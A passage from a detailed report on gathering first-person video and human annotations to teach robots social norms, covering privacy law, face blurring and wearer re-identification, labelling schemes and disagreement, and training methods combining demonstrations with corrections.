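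India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 also exempts personal and domestic use, but Ana's paid filming in Bengaluru would not qualify. The company would have to tell the guests its purpose and get their consent, because the Act has no general equivalent of the EU's legitimate interest. The Act also has no special category for health data, so the blood test gets the same protection as the seating plan. It is stricter about the nine-year-old, since a company needs verifiable parental consent for anyone under 18 and generally may not track children or monitor their behaviour. That restriction could rule out studying how parents correct them. But the rules published in November 2025 delay most of these duties until May 2027.

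### Telling people, and switching off

Camera glasses usually have a small light that shows when they are recording. Soares cites a survey by the German organisation HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. The French regulator CNIL, in *Smart glasses*, also considers such lights insufficient because people can see them only from nearby. European regulators want brighter lights, sounds or spoken cues, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*.

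Better notice makes the recordings less natural. The EDPB warns that people who feel watched may suppress spontaneity and conform to what seems socially acceptable, much as the Canadian hospital staff cleaned their hands more often in front of auditors. A team should still give notice, and do so early. If Ana asks her friend a week before the dinner, the guests can refuse without a scene, and those who come will have had time to get used to the idea. A beep every few minutes would also warn them, but it would interrupt the conversation she came to record.

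A physical shutter is the surest way to pause recording, because people can see that it is closed. Software can help when the wearer forgets to pause. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023) describes PlaceAvoider, which recognises rooms the wearer has marked as sensitive, such as a bathroom, and stops the sharing of images taken there. Other systems detect bystanders, or screens that might show a card number, so that the wearer can review those images before sharing them. These systems all act after the camera has taken the picture, so somebody still has to protect the original.

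### How well blurring works

Most teams blur faces automatically. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024), which contains more than 200 hours of first-person video, used the face detector RetinaFace. The detector found over 87% of faces in an audit of about 3,000 of the hardest cases, and over 99% in 150 typical frames.

A detector that finds 99% of faces can still leave people identifiable, because a face appears in many frames and one clear frame may be enough to recognise it. If the detector missed one face in a hundred at random, a face visible for ten seconds at 30 frames a second would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of being clear in at least one of the 300 frames. In practice, misses tend to cluster when somebody turns sideways or reaches across the table, so fewer clips would have a clear frame, but those clips would have several. *RoboCap-10k* tracks each face forwards and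 backwards through the video and blurs the frames where the detector lost it.

First-person video is difficult for face detectors trained on ordinary photographs because it shows faces from above, at the distorted edge of the picture or behind a raised hand. *RoboCap-10k* therefore trained its own detector on about 1,000 hours of footage with faces marked by people. On video from its eye cameras, one of the hardest cases, the detector still found only 88.8% of faces.

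EgoBlur, a tool that Meta built for first-person video, has similar gaps. *EgoEMS* (2025), a set of recordings of emergency medical work, added a second round of detection because EgoBlur can miss faces that are partly hidden or seen from the side. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) tested EgoBlur on street scenes. At its default setting, which blurs only detections with a confidence score of at least 0.9, EgoBlur missed many objects, so the researchers also ran it at 0.5. Looser detection also produces more false alarms. When the researchers removed a rule in their own system that ignored faces under 8 pixels, it caught a few more faces but produced about five times as many false alarms.

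People therefore have to check the results. Grauman and colleagues report that reviewers at one Ego4D site spent 780 hours on 500 hours of video, of which only 115 hours went through detailed correction. If every hour needed it, as on a busy ward, review would take about 3.4 hours per hour of video at the same rates, or some 170 hours for the 50 hours filmed in Porto.

### Recognising the person behind the camera

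Video from a wearable camera can reveal who wore it, even though the wearer's face is rarely in the picture. Hoshen and Peleg (2014), in *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, recognised wearers from the way the camera moved as they walked, which blurring every face would not have hidden. A few seconds of video were enough to pick the right person more than 90% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing.

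*EgoPrivacy* tested the same threat on a larger scale. Given one clip, a model had to find another by the same wearer. After training on labelled examples, the best model's first choice was right 81% of the time, against 0.6% for guessing. It also matched a clip to video of the wearer from another camera 50% of the time. On a different collection of home videos, the success rates were 72% and 45%. The model may have relied partly on the room rather than the person, since people often film several clips in one place, but this makes no difference to an attacker.

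Without that training, no model got more than about 7% right on either task, but the paper's abstract lists identity among the things models can recover with 70–80% accuracy without special training. For age, the best model without that training put 79.6% of wearers in the right group, only slightly better than the 79.5% it would have scored by always naming the most common group. The realistic danger comes from someone who already has labelled video of the wearers, such as an employer or a data company.

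Identifying Ana also exposes her friends, because anyone who knows that her glasses filmed the dinner can guess who the blurred host is, and then whose blood test it was.

### What happens to the frown

Each protection removes something different from the father's frown and the parent's "enough".

| Protection | What remains of the two corrections | Who could still recognise the people |
|---|---|---|
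| Blurred faces, original sound | The word and its tone, but no frown | Anyone who knows their voices |
| Original faces, no sound | The frown and the parent's expression | Anyone who knows their faces |
| Blurred faces, muffled voices | Tone and timing | Perhaps family and friends |
| Body positions only | Distance, timing, a turn of the head | Perhaps someone who knows how they move |
| Labels made on the device | Whatever the software was built to notice | Someone who knows the date and the guests |
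| Re-enactment by performers | A performer's version of both | Someone who recognises the story |
| Original under restricted access | Everything | Everyone with access |

*EgoVeil* (2026) describes a trade-off in altering whole images. Weak changes can leave sensitive details visible, and strong ones make the video less useful. How much less depends on the use. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues (2022) blurred the faces in ImageNet and found that programs trained on the blurred images lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy in recognising objects, a task that rarely requires seeing faces. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on corrections of everyday behaviour, so the evidence on how blurring affects their usefulness is indirect.

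The most worrying evidence about blurring bystanders' faces comes from a study of surgical masks. Claus-Christian Carbon (2020) showed people photographs of faces with and without a mask, and they often mistook happy, sad and angry masked faces for neutral ones. A blur hides more of the face than a mask does, and such mistakes matter in a norm dataset because a neutral face looks like consent.

Body language can make up for some of this. Hillel Aviezer and colleagues (2012) found that people looking at photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost a point could tell winners from losers by the body, but not by the face alone. Those reactions were intense, though, and a father who dislikes phones at the table is unlikely to show it so visibly. Tone of voice may be a better cue to mild disapproval. Nalini Ambady and colleagues (2002) muffled ten-second clips of surgeons talking to patients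 until the words were unintelligible. Listeners' ratings of how dominant and how concerned the voices sounded still helped to distinguish surgeons whom patients had sued from those they had not.

Blurring faces does the most damage where people object only by a look. Suppose, as in the train carriage example, that somebody reacts to a call with probability .2 if there is a rule against it and .01 if there is not. The team records 20 phone calls at dinner tables, and every objection is a frown. With the faces blurred, all 20 calls appear to draw no objection. A system that starts from even odds would then conclude, at about 70 to 1, that there is no rule against phones at dinner, and recording more blurred dinners would only make it more certain. The labels should therefore mark a reaction as hidden whenever the blur could have covered one, so that the system learns nothing from it.

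The glasses can avoid storing faces by processing video on the device. They could record the positions of people's joints, or note that someone frowned, and delete the video within seconds. Body positions work well for studying the norms about distance that justified filming on the ward, such as how close a nurse stands to a sleeping patient. But nobody can check a label once the video is gone. If the glasses mislabel a frown at a bad oyster as disapproval of someone using a phone, the error stays in the data.

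Labels for feelings may also be illegal. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and a ward is a workplace. The ban does not cover detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Software that records "frowned" is therefore legally safer than software that records "annoyed", and its record is also more accurate.

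### Performing the scene again

In a re-enactment, one trusted person watches the original recording and writes down who did what, the wording, the gestures and the pauses. That person also changes names and other identifying facts, for example by turning a conversation about a blood test into one about a problem at work. Performers who have agreed to let anyone see their faces and hear their voices then act out the scene. If three performers need 20 minutes per scene, 100 scenes take about 100 hours of their time, which is less than it takes to check the blurring on 50 hours of footage from a hospital ward.

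The performers will not reproduce the original exactly. Rebecca Jürgens and colleagues (2011) took emotional speech from German radio interviews and had actors speak the same words. The acted versions differed measurably from the real ones. Their pitch, for example, varied more. A robot trained on such performances might wait for a plainer sign of annoyance than real people give. Having the original speakers perform their own scene again might help, but they will probably be less rude after reading a transcript of what they said.

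Re-enacted scenes also don't show how often a behavior occurs, because the team decides how many scenes to make. The team can take those counts from the original scenes, where a trusted coder notes, for example, that 12 of 20 calls drew a frown, and use the re-enactments only to show what a frown looks like.

### Keeping the originals under lock

The alternative is to leave the data unaltered and limit who sees it. *Curate, Connect, Inquire* (Zhou, Modak and colleagues, 2025) describes how robotics teams at the University of Texas at Austin handled this. In one study where facial expressions mattered, the researchers asked for permission to publish the sessions without blurring, and all but one participant agreed. This suggests that teams sometimes blur the faces of people who would not have minded, although these participants had volunteered for a robot study and a family at dinner may be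 less willing. In another study, people wore stress sensors in a room with robots. The team published the sensor readings in full but only excerpts and themes from the group discussions, because somebody might have recognised the speakers.

Different parts of one recording can also have different levels of access. On the Porto ward, the original video could stay on a locked server in the hospital, where approved researchers run their programs without taking copies. Outsiders would get the body positions, counts and re-enacted scenes. How well this protects the video depends on how the people with access behave. A model trained inside the hospital may also have memorised parts of the video, particularly if it can generate video itself, so the hospital has to test what the model can reproduce before releasing it.

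Descriptions can identify people even when pictures do not. On a ward with 40 staff, most combinations of gender, age group, first language and role would fit no more than one person. Publishing only whether the person who objected was senior or junior to the other person keeps most of what a learner needs and reveals much less about who they are.

Two tests on about 50 clips would show whether the protections hide people's identities while leaving their objections visible. For the first, Britain's data protection regulator recommends checking what a determined person without special skills could find out. Colleagues on a ward are more likely than strangers to recognise each other, so the team can ask a few staff who have agreed to keep the results confidential to name the people in the protected clips. If they can, the clips should not leave the hospital. The second test uses a set of clips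 in which half contain an objection. One group watches the originals, another watches the protected versions, and both say whether anybody minded. If the first group spots 22 of 25 objections and the second spots nine, the protection has hidden more than half of the corrections, and re-enactment or restricted access will work better than blurring.

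## Labelling the recordings and handling disagreement

Before footage can be used to teach norms, annotators must record what happened, which norm applied and whether anyone broke it. They often disagree, sometimes because one of them was careless or the camera missed something, and sometimes because they saw the same act clearly but hold different norms. A team can tell these cases apart later only if it stores the labels in enough detail from the start.

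### From a clip to a record

Suppose a camera on the Porto ward films 24 seconds during rest hour. A woman is visiting her father while the man in the next bed sleeps. Her phone rings, and she answers and talks at normal volume. A nurse across the room puts a finger to his lips and points at the door. She says "sorry" and finishes the call in the corridor.

An annotator can turn this into a record in six steps.

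1. Cut the clip so that it starts before the phone rings and ends after the visitor has left. A shorter clip might omit the sleeping man or her response to the nurse.
2. Describe the place, the people and their roles, without judging anybody.
3. Write the norm as a sentence, with the condition under which it applies. "No phones" would be wrong, because visitors may phone from the corridor.
4. Mark the norm as followed or broken. Two more options cover clips where no norm applies and clips where the annotator can't tell.
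5. Record any correction, including who gave it, to whom, how and when, and what the other person did next.
6. Add the annotator's code, role and reason.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clip | Ward camera 3, 0.0 to 24.0 seconds |
| Situation | Room with four beds, rest hour, a patient asleep two metres away |
| Person acting | Visitor |
| Person affected | Sleeping patient |
| Others present | Nurse, visitor's father |
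| Act | Answers a phone and talks at normal volume, 8.0 to 15.5 seconds |
| Norm | Take phone calls outside the room while a patient is asleep |
| Status | Broken |
| Correction | Nurse to visitor at 13.2 seconds, finger to lips, then points at the door |
| Response | Says "sorry", is in the corridor by 21.0 seconds |
| Hidden from view | Father's face |
| Annotator | N07, nurse, fairly sure |
| Reason | "He'd only just got to sleep." |

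The clip yields a second record, because the visitor follows the same norm when she walks out. A single label for all 24 seconds would lose one of the two records.

Pujari and Goldwasser's (2024) *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations* similarly separates facts, such as the setting and relationships, from norms and violations. It defines each norm by its setting, who should follow it, who experiences the consequences, and a sketch of a violation. For "respect for authority", subordinates should follow the norm, and a violation means deliberately going against the people in charge. Annotators used clustering software to help sort about 67,000 norm descriptions written by a language model into 35 such norms, but these covered only 64% of the descriptions. A team should therefore let annotators write norms in their own words before grouping them, since a fixed list would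 force many norms into the wrong category.

A short list of categories works better for reactions. *Beyond Right and Wrong* uses eight: doing nothing, gossiping, confronting someone verbally, confronting them physically, informing an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating. A ward would need to add a category for gestures, such as the nurse putting his finger to his lips.

Norms about distance or time need numbers. May, Flek and Welch (2024), in *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*, gave annotators situations that contained a number, and a verdict on each, and asked them to replace the number with the range that would fit the verdict. An annotator on the ward could likewise give the range of distances at which a robot may wait beside a bed, which is more useful than labelling one distance "too close".

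### DARPA's known and hidden norms

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for norm labelling on a much larger scale. Its Computational Cultural Understanding programme (CCU), which ran from 2022 to 2025 (NIST, *Past Projects*), was meant to help military personnel who speak only one language deal with people from other cultures. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which supplies language data to researchers, provided text, audio and video conversations and definitions of the norms. NIST, the American standards agency, scored the systems that research teams built. Most of the norms concerned speech, but DARPA (2021) told applicants that they could also work on detecting norms outside language.

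*Computational Cultural Understanding Program Evaluation Plan for Eval3* (Tong, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the January 2025 test would work. The test covered Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. A system had to find each place where a norm applied and label it "adhere" or "violate". For some norms, called known, the teams received definitions and labelled examples in advance. Other norms, called hidden, also occurred in the practice recordings, but LDC did not reveal them until the systems had finished.

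1. LDC released the practice recordings, with labels for the known norms only.
2. Each team could define up to five further norms that its system had discovered and submit them for checking.
3. LDC released the test recordings, and the teams sent NIST their systems' output.
4. LDC revealed the hidden norms, and each team stated which of its discovered norms matched them.
5. NIST chose a varied subset of recordings, and people checked whether each norm that the system had reported there was correct.

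Hidden norms are a good idea for any collector, because a robot on a new ward will also meet norms that nobody listed. But the scoring was lenient. The main measure was precision, the share of reported norms that the checkers accepted. If a recording contains 100 instances of a norm and a system reports ten, nine of them correctly, its precision is 90% even though it missed 91 instances. Discovered norms that a team did not match to anything received no score. LDC also labelled a small part of the data from scratch, so NIST could measure what the systems missed there.

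Human checkers can accept a norm that the original annotators overlooked, which an automatic comparison would count as an error. But a checker who sees a proposed answer may accept it even if they wouldn't have given it on an empty form. A team can measure this by adding deliberately wrong labels and counting how many the checkers accept.

Each row of a system's output contained the file, a norm number, the start and end times, the status and a confidence score. The score applied only to whether the norm was present. A row could therefore have a high score because a request was easy to detect, even if the status, which recorded whether the request was rude, was unreliable. A record for training should have separate confidence ratings for the norm and the status.

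The timing rules also became looser. NIST's *CCU Eval Plan 20220221* (2023) required an overlap of at least 0.2, meaning the time two segments share divided by the total time they cover. If a system marks seconds 10 to 20 and an annotator marks 15 to 25, the overlap is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The later plan counted any overlap for the part that LDC labelled. This is precise enough to find a rude remark in an hour of talk, but not to teach a robot whether to speak half a second later.

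The public results are disappointing for a programme with six evaluation cycles. NIST's web page *DARPA Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU) Program* (2026), last updated in August, describes the evaluations but gives no scores or figures for agreement between annotators. The plan for January 2025 called for three independent sets of emotion labels, which would allow agreement to be measured, but for norms it relied mainly on checkers.

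Other researchers have still found the data useful. Pujari and Goldwasser report that its Chinese text alone contains 6,763 conversations with 98,821 turns. In *CLUE*, Wu, Wu and Goldwasser (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on norm violations in the Mandarin conversations. Its weighted F1, which combines false alarms and misses and gives common labels more weight, was 89.3 out of 100 before training and 98.2 afterwards. A high score is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is. If 95% of the labels in a test were "adhere", a program that always answered "adhere" would score about 93.

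Wu and colleagues also provide some evidence for keeping the reason in each record. Training the model on the labels alone lowered its score for norm violations to 85.8. Training it on written reasoning that quoted the relevant lines of the conversation raised the score to 96.3, and further training produced the rest of the gain. Language models wrote and refined that reasoning, so annotators' own short reasons might help less.

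### Agreement in the MINDS dialogues

Researchers at SRI International who worked on the DARPA programme recorded a much smaller set of real conversations, with 31 dialogues and 835 utterances (Sahu, Som and colleagues, 2025, *MINDS*). In each dialogue, one person spoke only English and the other only Mandarin (16) or Spanish (15). Eleven annotators labelled the norm behind each utterance and whether the speaker had followed it.

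One utterance can need two labels. A speaker in the set says, "I want the junior surgeon who performed the operation to be fired." The annotators marked this both as a request that followed the norms for requests and as a criticism that broke the norms for criticism. They could not have recorded both judgements on a form that allowed only one norm.

Every turn has labels from at least one annotator, and many have labels from two or more. Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa and report that it was high in several sessions, but they do not give the values. This omission is serious because violations are rare in the set, so annotators can agree on most turns without agreeing on a single violation.

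Kappa corrects the observed agreement between annotators for the agreement expected by chance. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 turns and each marks five as violations, but only one turn is on both lists. They agree on 92 turns, but they would agree on about 90.5 by chance (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), so kappa is only 0.16. A team should publish kappa together with the number of violations that both annotators found.

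The dialogues also show why a labelling form needs an option for "no norm applies". Sahu and colleagues instructed the language models they tested to give the status "violation" to any utterance with no identifiable norm. A machine trained on such labels could learn to treat small talk as a violation.

### How many ratings a scene needs

The record above has one annotator, which is enough to describe what happened but not to establish what a community thinks of it. To establish that, the team needs ratings from many people. How many people depends on how precise the average rating has to be.

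The standard error measures how far an average rating is likely to be from the average the team would get by asking everybody. It equals s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of individual ratings and n is the number of raters. In the American survey that compared people with GPT-4.5, s was about 2.02 points on a scale from 0 to 9, so a standard error of e requires about (2.02 ÷ e)² raters.

| Standard error | Ratings per scene | Ratings for 100 scenes |
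|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 16 | 1,600 |
| 0.32 | about 40 | 4,000 |
| 0.2 | about 102 | 10,200 |
| 0.1 | about 410 | 41,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many ratings, so the last row is rarely worth the money. If people rate shouting at a bedside 1.5 on average, 16 ratings are enough to decide that a robot shouldn't do it. More ratings help when a scene falls near the middle of the scale or when the team wants to compare two groups. With 40 nurses and 40 visitors, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.45, so a gap of less than about 0.9 could easily be due to chance.

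The number also varies between actions. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, in *Mind Your Manners!*, generated 1,000 pictures of a living room with a robot in it and collected 15 sets of ratings for each. Raters scored how appropriate actions such as vacuuming or carrying drinks would be in the scene. Differences between scenes accounted for 34% of the variation in single ratings for mopping near the robot, but only 4% for carrying drinks in a given direction.

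A standard formula gives the number of raters a team needs for 80% of the variation in the averages to reflect real differences between scenes. The number is 4(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ, where ρ is the share for a single rating. This gives about eight raters for mopping and 91 for carrying drinks. The figure for drinks may be high because people agree that a robot can carry them in nearly any scene, which leaves few differences to measure. The team should look at the averages before paying for 91 ratings.

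When the question is only whether someone broke a norm, the team can start with five annotators per clip and add 35 more wherever those five disagree. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 clips, 95% of people would give the same answer, and in the other 100 they would split 60 to 40. The first five would disagree on about 204 of the clear clips and 91 of the contested ones. The team would then collect roughly 15,300 labels, instead of the 40,000 needed for 40 annotators to label every clip, and would miss only about nine contested clips.

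### Carelessness, unclear scenes and real differences

Suppose 20 nurses and 20 visitors watch the clip of the phone call, and 22 of the 40 say the woman broke a norm. The team has to find out why the other 18 disagree.

Some annotators are careless, and they make mistakes even on easy clips. Tjomsland and colleagues asked their raters whether the scene contained a child or an animal, which anyone who had looked at the picture could answer. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of getting one yes-or-no question right, but only about a 3% chance of getting five right. A team can also repeat some clips a week later, because a careful annotator will mostly give the same answer twice.

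Dropping annotators who often disagree with the majority is risky when the labels concern social norms. Tjomsland and colleagues mention an earlier method, which they did not need themselves, that ranks contributors and cuts 15 judgements per item to the 10 with higher agreement. If five of the 15 raters are night nurses with stricter rules about noise, this method could remove all five, and the remaining labels would look more reliable. It is safer to judge annotators only by trap questions, repeated clips and scenes that nearly everyone finds obvious.

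An unclear scene confuses even careful annotators, and the disagreement is limited to certain clips. The quickest way to detect it is to read annotators' written reasons, which Tjomsland and colleagues also collected. If one annotator writes that the man in the next bed was asleep and another that he was watching television, they disagree about a fact. The team can then add to the description that he was asleep and ask again. If the split changes from 22 against 18 to 38 against 2, the unclear picture was causing the disagreement. If nobody knows whether he was asleep, "can't tell" is the right label.

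A real difference in norms remains after both checks, because the same people repeat their answers and agree on the facts but cite different rules, such as "patients need sleep" and "a quick call is fine". Such differences often follow people's roles or backgrounds. Suppose 16 of the 20 nurses say that the woman broke a norm, but only six of the 20 visitors do. If the two groups held the same view, a gap this large would appear less than once in 500 comparisons. But a team that divides its annotators by age, gender, language and a dozen other traits will find some gaps by chance, so it should confirm any difference with new clips before relying on it.

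### What to store when people disagree

The simplest choice is a majority label. For the phone call, that label would be "broken", because 22 of 40 people chose it. With only three annotators drawn from the same population, the majority label would be "followed" about 43% of the time. Storing the distribution of labels preserves the split, and storing individual labels also records who chose each one.

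| What the team stores | The phone call | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Broken | That 18 people disagreed |
| Distribution | 55% broken, 45% followed | That the split follows roles |
| Individual labels | 80% of nurses say broken, 30% of visitors | Nothing in this table |

A team can calculate the majority label and the distribution of labels from the individual labels, but it can't recover the individual labels from either, so it should always store them, even if it has no plans to use them yet. A machine trained on the majority label would learn to treat the phone call as a clear offence. With the distribution, it could learn that people disagree about the case, which would be a reason to ask or to choose the more cautious action.

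Developers can also predict what each person would say. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, borrowed the method that video services use to recommend films. They tested it on MannersDB+, an extension of the living-room pictures with three kinds of robot and 9,238 annotations by 444 people. Each scene has only about three annotations, far too few for a precise average, but each person contributed about 21.

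StARS predicts the rating that person u would give to action a in scene i as

(p_u ⊙ (q_i + h_i) + h_i) · r_a + b_u + b_i + b

Here p_u is a list of numbers representing the person's tastes, q_i represents the scene as learned from its ratings, h_i is calculated from the scene's layout, and r_a represents the action. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The b terms adjust for people who rate everything generously, for scenes where most actions get high ratings, and for the overall average. Training adjusts all these numbers until the predictions are close to the ratings people gave.

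Ozbey and colleagues compared five models that used only the scene with versions that also accounted for the individual rater. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from .28–.31 to .53–.57. The best version explained about 32% of the variation in ratings, compared with 10% for the best scene-only model. On another dataset, in which 12 people rated how a robot moved around others, the highest correlation rose only from .92 to .94. Those raters probably agreed with each other much more.

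The gain on MannersDB+ is large, but differences in norms may not account for all of it. Some of it may come from b_u, since the ratings of someone who gives everything a 4 are easy to predict once a system has seen a few of them. The system may also have learned about a scene from other people's ratings. Developers could separate these effects by adding the terms one at a time and comparing the results.

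The test also split individual annotations at random, so most people in the test set had other ratings in the training set. A robot on the ward would have no ratings from a newly admitted patient, so it would have to start with the distribution for patients in general and adjust as the patient corrects it. It would still need a rule for when that patient wants conversation and the person in the next bed wants quiet.

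Individual labels can also reveal who the annotators are, so the team should protect their identities as it does those of the people in the recordings.

### Language models as annotators

Language models could do much of this work for much less money, and they can also write the scenes themselves. In *NormDial*, Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) tried both with ChatGPT. They started from LDC's norms for ten kinds of speech, such as apologising, criticising and responding to compliments, and had the model suggest more. Annotators who had lived for at least ten years in China or the United States checked these, leaving 133 Chinese norms and 134 American ones. For each norm, ChatGPT listed places where it might matter, expanded each into a situation, and wrote a conversation in which somebody followed or broke the norm. This produced 4,231 dialogues with 29,550 turns.

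ChatGPT then labelled each turn as following the norm, breaking it or being irrelevant to it. People checked its labels in 200 dialogues per language. Of the turns it marked as violations, only 54% in Chinese and 51% in English were correct. Many of the wrongly marked turns led up to the violation. In a dialogue about a rude request, the model might also mark the harmless remark before it. A robot trained on such labels could learn to avoid acceptable ways of starting a conversation.

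That weakness is probably much smaller now. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026 with no special training, scored 97 on violations in the Mandarin conversations. The two tests differ, but a current model should be able to draft most records. People can then check every violation it reports, plus a random sample of the turns where it found none. If they find no missed violations in 100 sampled turns, the miss rate among such turns is probably below 3%.

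Invented dialogues are tidier than real conversation, and better models may not fix this. Raters scored the Chinese ones 3.94 out of 5 for coherence and 3.66 for interest, compared with 3.28 and 2.53 for LDC's transcripts of videos. Li and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign of quality, and the invented dialogues are more readable. But they are poor material for teaching a machine when to speak, because real people interrupt each other, trail off and talk about nothing much. Like re-enacted scenes, invented dialogues also can't show how often people break these norms. They are most useful for practising the record format and for covering situations that a team can't film.

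Models are least suitable for supplying reactions that a recording doesn't show. For *Beyond Right and Wrong*, 871 Americans judged how people would and should react to 450 norm violations. Doing nothing made up 22% of the reactions they expected from family and close friends, 38% from acquaintances and 60% from strangers. The six models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, predicted too much punishment and were less accurate for more distant relationships. Their average F1 score for predicting whether somebody would act against the offender fell from about .8 for close relationships to .48 for strangers.

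The models' answers also varied less than people's, so asking a model 40 times does not replace asking 40 people. The model's answers would cluster around a judgement that may be too harsh. A model also should not be used to fill in a reaction that the ward camera missed, because it might add a reprimand that nobody gave.

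## Training on the data and testing what was learned

A system learns from demonstrations to predict which action a person would take, and from corrections to predict which actions people will object to. If it is trained only on demonstrations, it copies people's bad manners. If it is trained only on corrections, it learns what to avoid but not what to do.

### The two objectives and how to combine them

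Imitation learning trains a system to give a higher probability to the action that a person took in each recorded situation. If π(a|s) is the probability the system gives to action a in situation s, training minimizes the loss, which is the average of −ln π(a|s) over all the recordings. The lower the probability the system gave a recorded action, the more that action adds to the loss.

Suppose the team on the Porto ward records 100 moments when someone brings a meal while a doctor is talking to the patient. In 60 of them the person waits at the door, and in 40 the person walks in. A system that gives waiting a probability of .6 has a loss of 0.67, the lowest possible, while one that gives it .9 has a loss of 0.98. Training therefore penalises the system for being more polite than the people recorded, and another thousand recordings would only give it a more precise estimate of how often people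 walk in.

The developer can fit a second model to the corrections. Suppose somebody objected on eight of the 20 occasions when the robot walked in, and on one of the 20 when it waited, because a patient's soup was getting cold. The chance of an objection, c(s, a), is then about .4 for walking in and .05 for waiting. A standard way to combine the two models is to multiply each probability from the demonstrations by e^(−λc), where λ sets how heavily objections count, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

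| Action | Probability from demonstrations | Chance of an objection | Combined, λ = 5 | Combined, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the door | .60 | .05 | .90 | .98 |
| Walk in | .40 | .40 | .10 | .02 |

The demonstrations also keep the robot from staying at its charging station to avoid complaints. Nobody in the recordings skips the lunch round, so skipping it starts with a probability near zero and stays unlikely after the multiplication. Good behaviors that nobody demonstrated, such as flashing a light before entering, are unlikely for the same reason, so the team has to add them by steering the robot.

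When a nurse takes the controls and backs the robot out, the developer learns that waiting was better than entering. Developers can train a reward model directly on such comparisons. The model gives each action a score r and predicts that people prefer waiting to entering with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_wait − r_enter)). If waiting scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the takeovers.

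Both methods depend on people speaking up. If people on the ward object aloud only half the time they mind, eight objections in 20 visits mean that somebody minded about 16 of the visits. The team can estimate how often people who mind say so from staff answers to the question it sends each evening.

### Keeping what is normal apart from what is required

The program in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) stores what people do separately from what they ought to do. Each entry has a behaviour, usually a place, and two slots: one for how often people do it and one for whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. "People sometimes steal" fills only the first slot, and "You should not steal" fills only the second, so no number of reported thefts would lead the program to classify stealing as acceptable. By contrast, Malle and colleagues' definition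 requires that enough people comply, so a rule that most people broke would no longer count as a norm.

The program also keeps track of disagreement. It gives each statement a weight of .9 and leaves .1 uncommitted, because any speaker may be unreliable. In one example, a bus driver and a sign permit eating on the bus, two friends forbid it, and a stranger recommends it. The combined belief is about .48 that eating there is optional, .48 that it is impermissible and .04 that it is obligatory, which gives a robot good reason to ask.

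Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 simple sentences that taught a norm and 135 that did not. It found a norm in all of the 100 and wrongly found one in 4 of the 135. It also answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. Olson and Forbus had written or simplified many of the sentences themselves, so the test shows that the program can tell the two kinds of sentence apart, but not that it would understand what people say on a busy ward.

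A system trained on video can keep the same separation with one output trained on demonstrations, which predicts what people will do, and another trained on ratings and corrections, which limits what the robot may do. The meal robot needs both because it should predict that visitors will walk in without knocking, but still knock before it enters.

### What changed when people were in the recordings

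The best evidence that demonstrations can teach a robot to be considerate comes from HABIT, in which every recording shows an operator steering robot arms opposite another person. Song and colleagues trained two openly available robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on these recordings. For comparison, they trained separate versions on recordings of the same operator doing the same tasks with nobody opposite. Each version learned from about 200 recordings per task and was tested in 20 trials. A trial succeeded only if the robot handled the objects correctly, followed its partner's cues, and touched neither the partner nor anything the partner was holding.

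Four of the six test tasks allowed this comparison, because the other two are impossible without a partner. Training with people present helped both models, most of all when the robot and the person reached into the same space. π0.5 pulled back in all 92 conflicts the researchers counted on those tasks, but it completed only 65% of the waste-sorting trials because it fumbled the objects. On the doughnut task, training with people made little difference to π0.5. The spoken instruction already identified the doughnut, so the robot did not need to understand the pointing.

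The demonstrations needed more than a person's presence. In an early version of the waste task, operators stopped the arms when the partner reached over, and the trained robot often hit people. It learned to avoid them only after the operators began pulling the arms back. When partners pointed immediately after the instruction, the robot learned to move before they had pointed. Once the researchers varied the delay, it waited for up to four minutes, although no delay in the recordings exceeded 30 seconds.

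That wait suggests that the robot had learned more than the recorded cases. It also worked with two people at the table, a situation it had never seen, and avoided 44 of 46 collisions. Both failures happened when the two people moved at once. But π0.5's average success over the six tasks fell from 75.8% to 65.0% with people in unfamiliar clothing colours, and to 64.2% with people of unfamiliar build. Most of the added failures came from handling objects, though unfamiliar builds also made the robot worse at following a pointing hand.

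After training only on recordings with people present, the robot would not put bread in a container when it was alone, because it had learned to wait for somebody to point. Adding recordings without people fixed this, and the mixture gave the best results both with and without a partner. A team that records only social moments should therefore also record tasks with nobody else present, or its robot may fail to act when it is alone.

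Song and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to new tasks. After training on 41 other HABIT tasks, π0.5 did as well at waste sorting with 50 recordings of the task as it did with 200 recordings and no such training. The comparison version had no extra training of any kind, and much of the improvement was in handling objects, so the robot may have benefited from practice with the same arms as well as from practice around people.

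Blurring the faces in the training videos changed the success rate on each task by at most one trial in 20. This suggests that teams can safely blur faces when teaching a robot to yield or follow a gesture. It provides little evidence about whether a robot could still learn to recognize disapproval, because none of these tasks depended on somebody's expression.

### Copying players and stating principles

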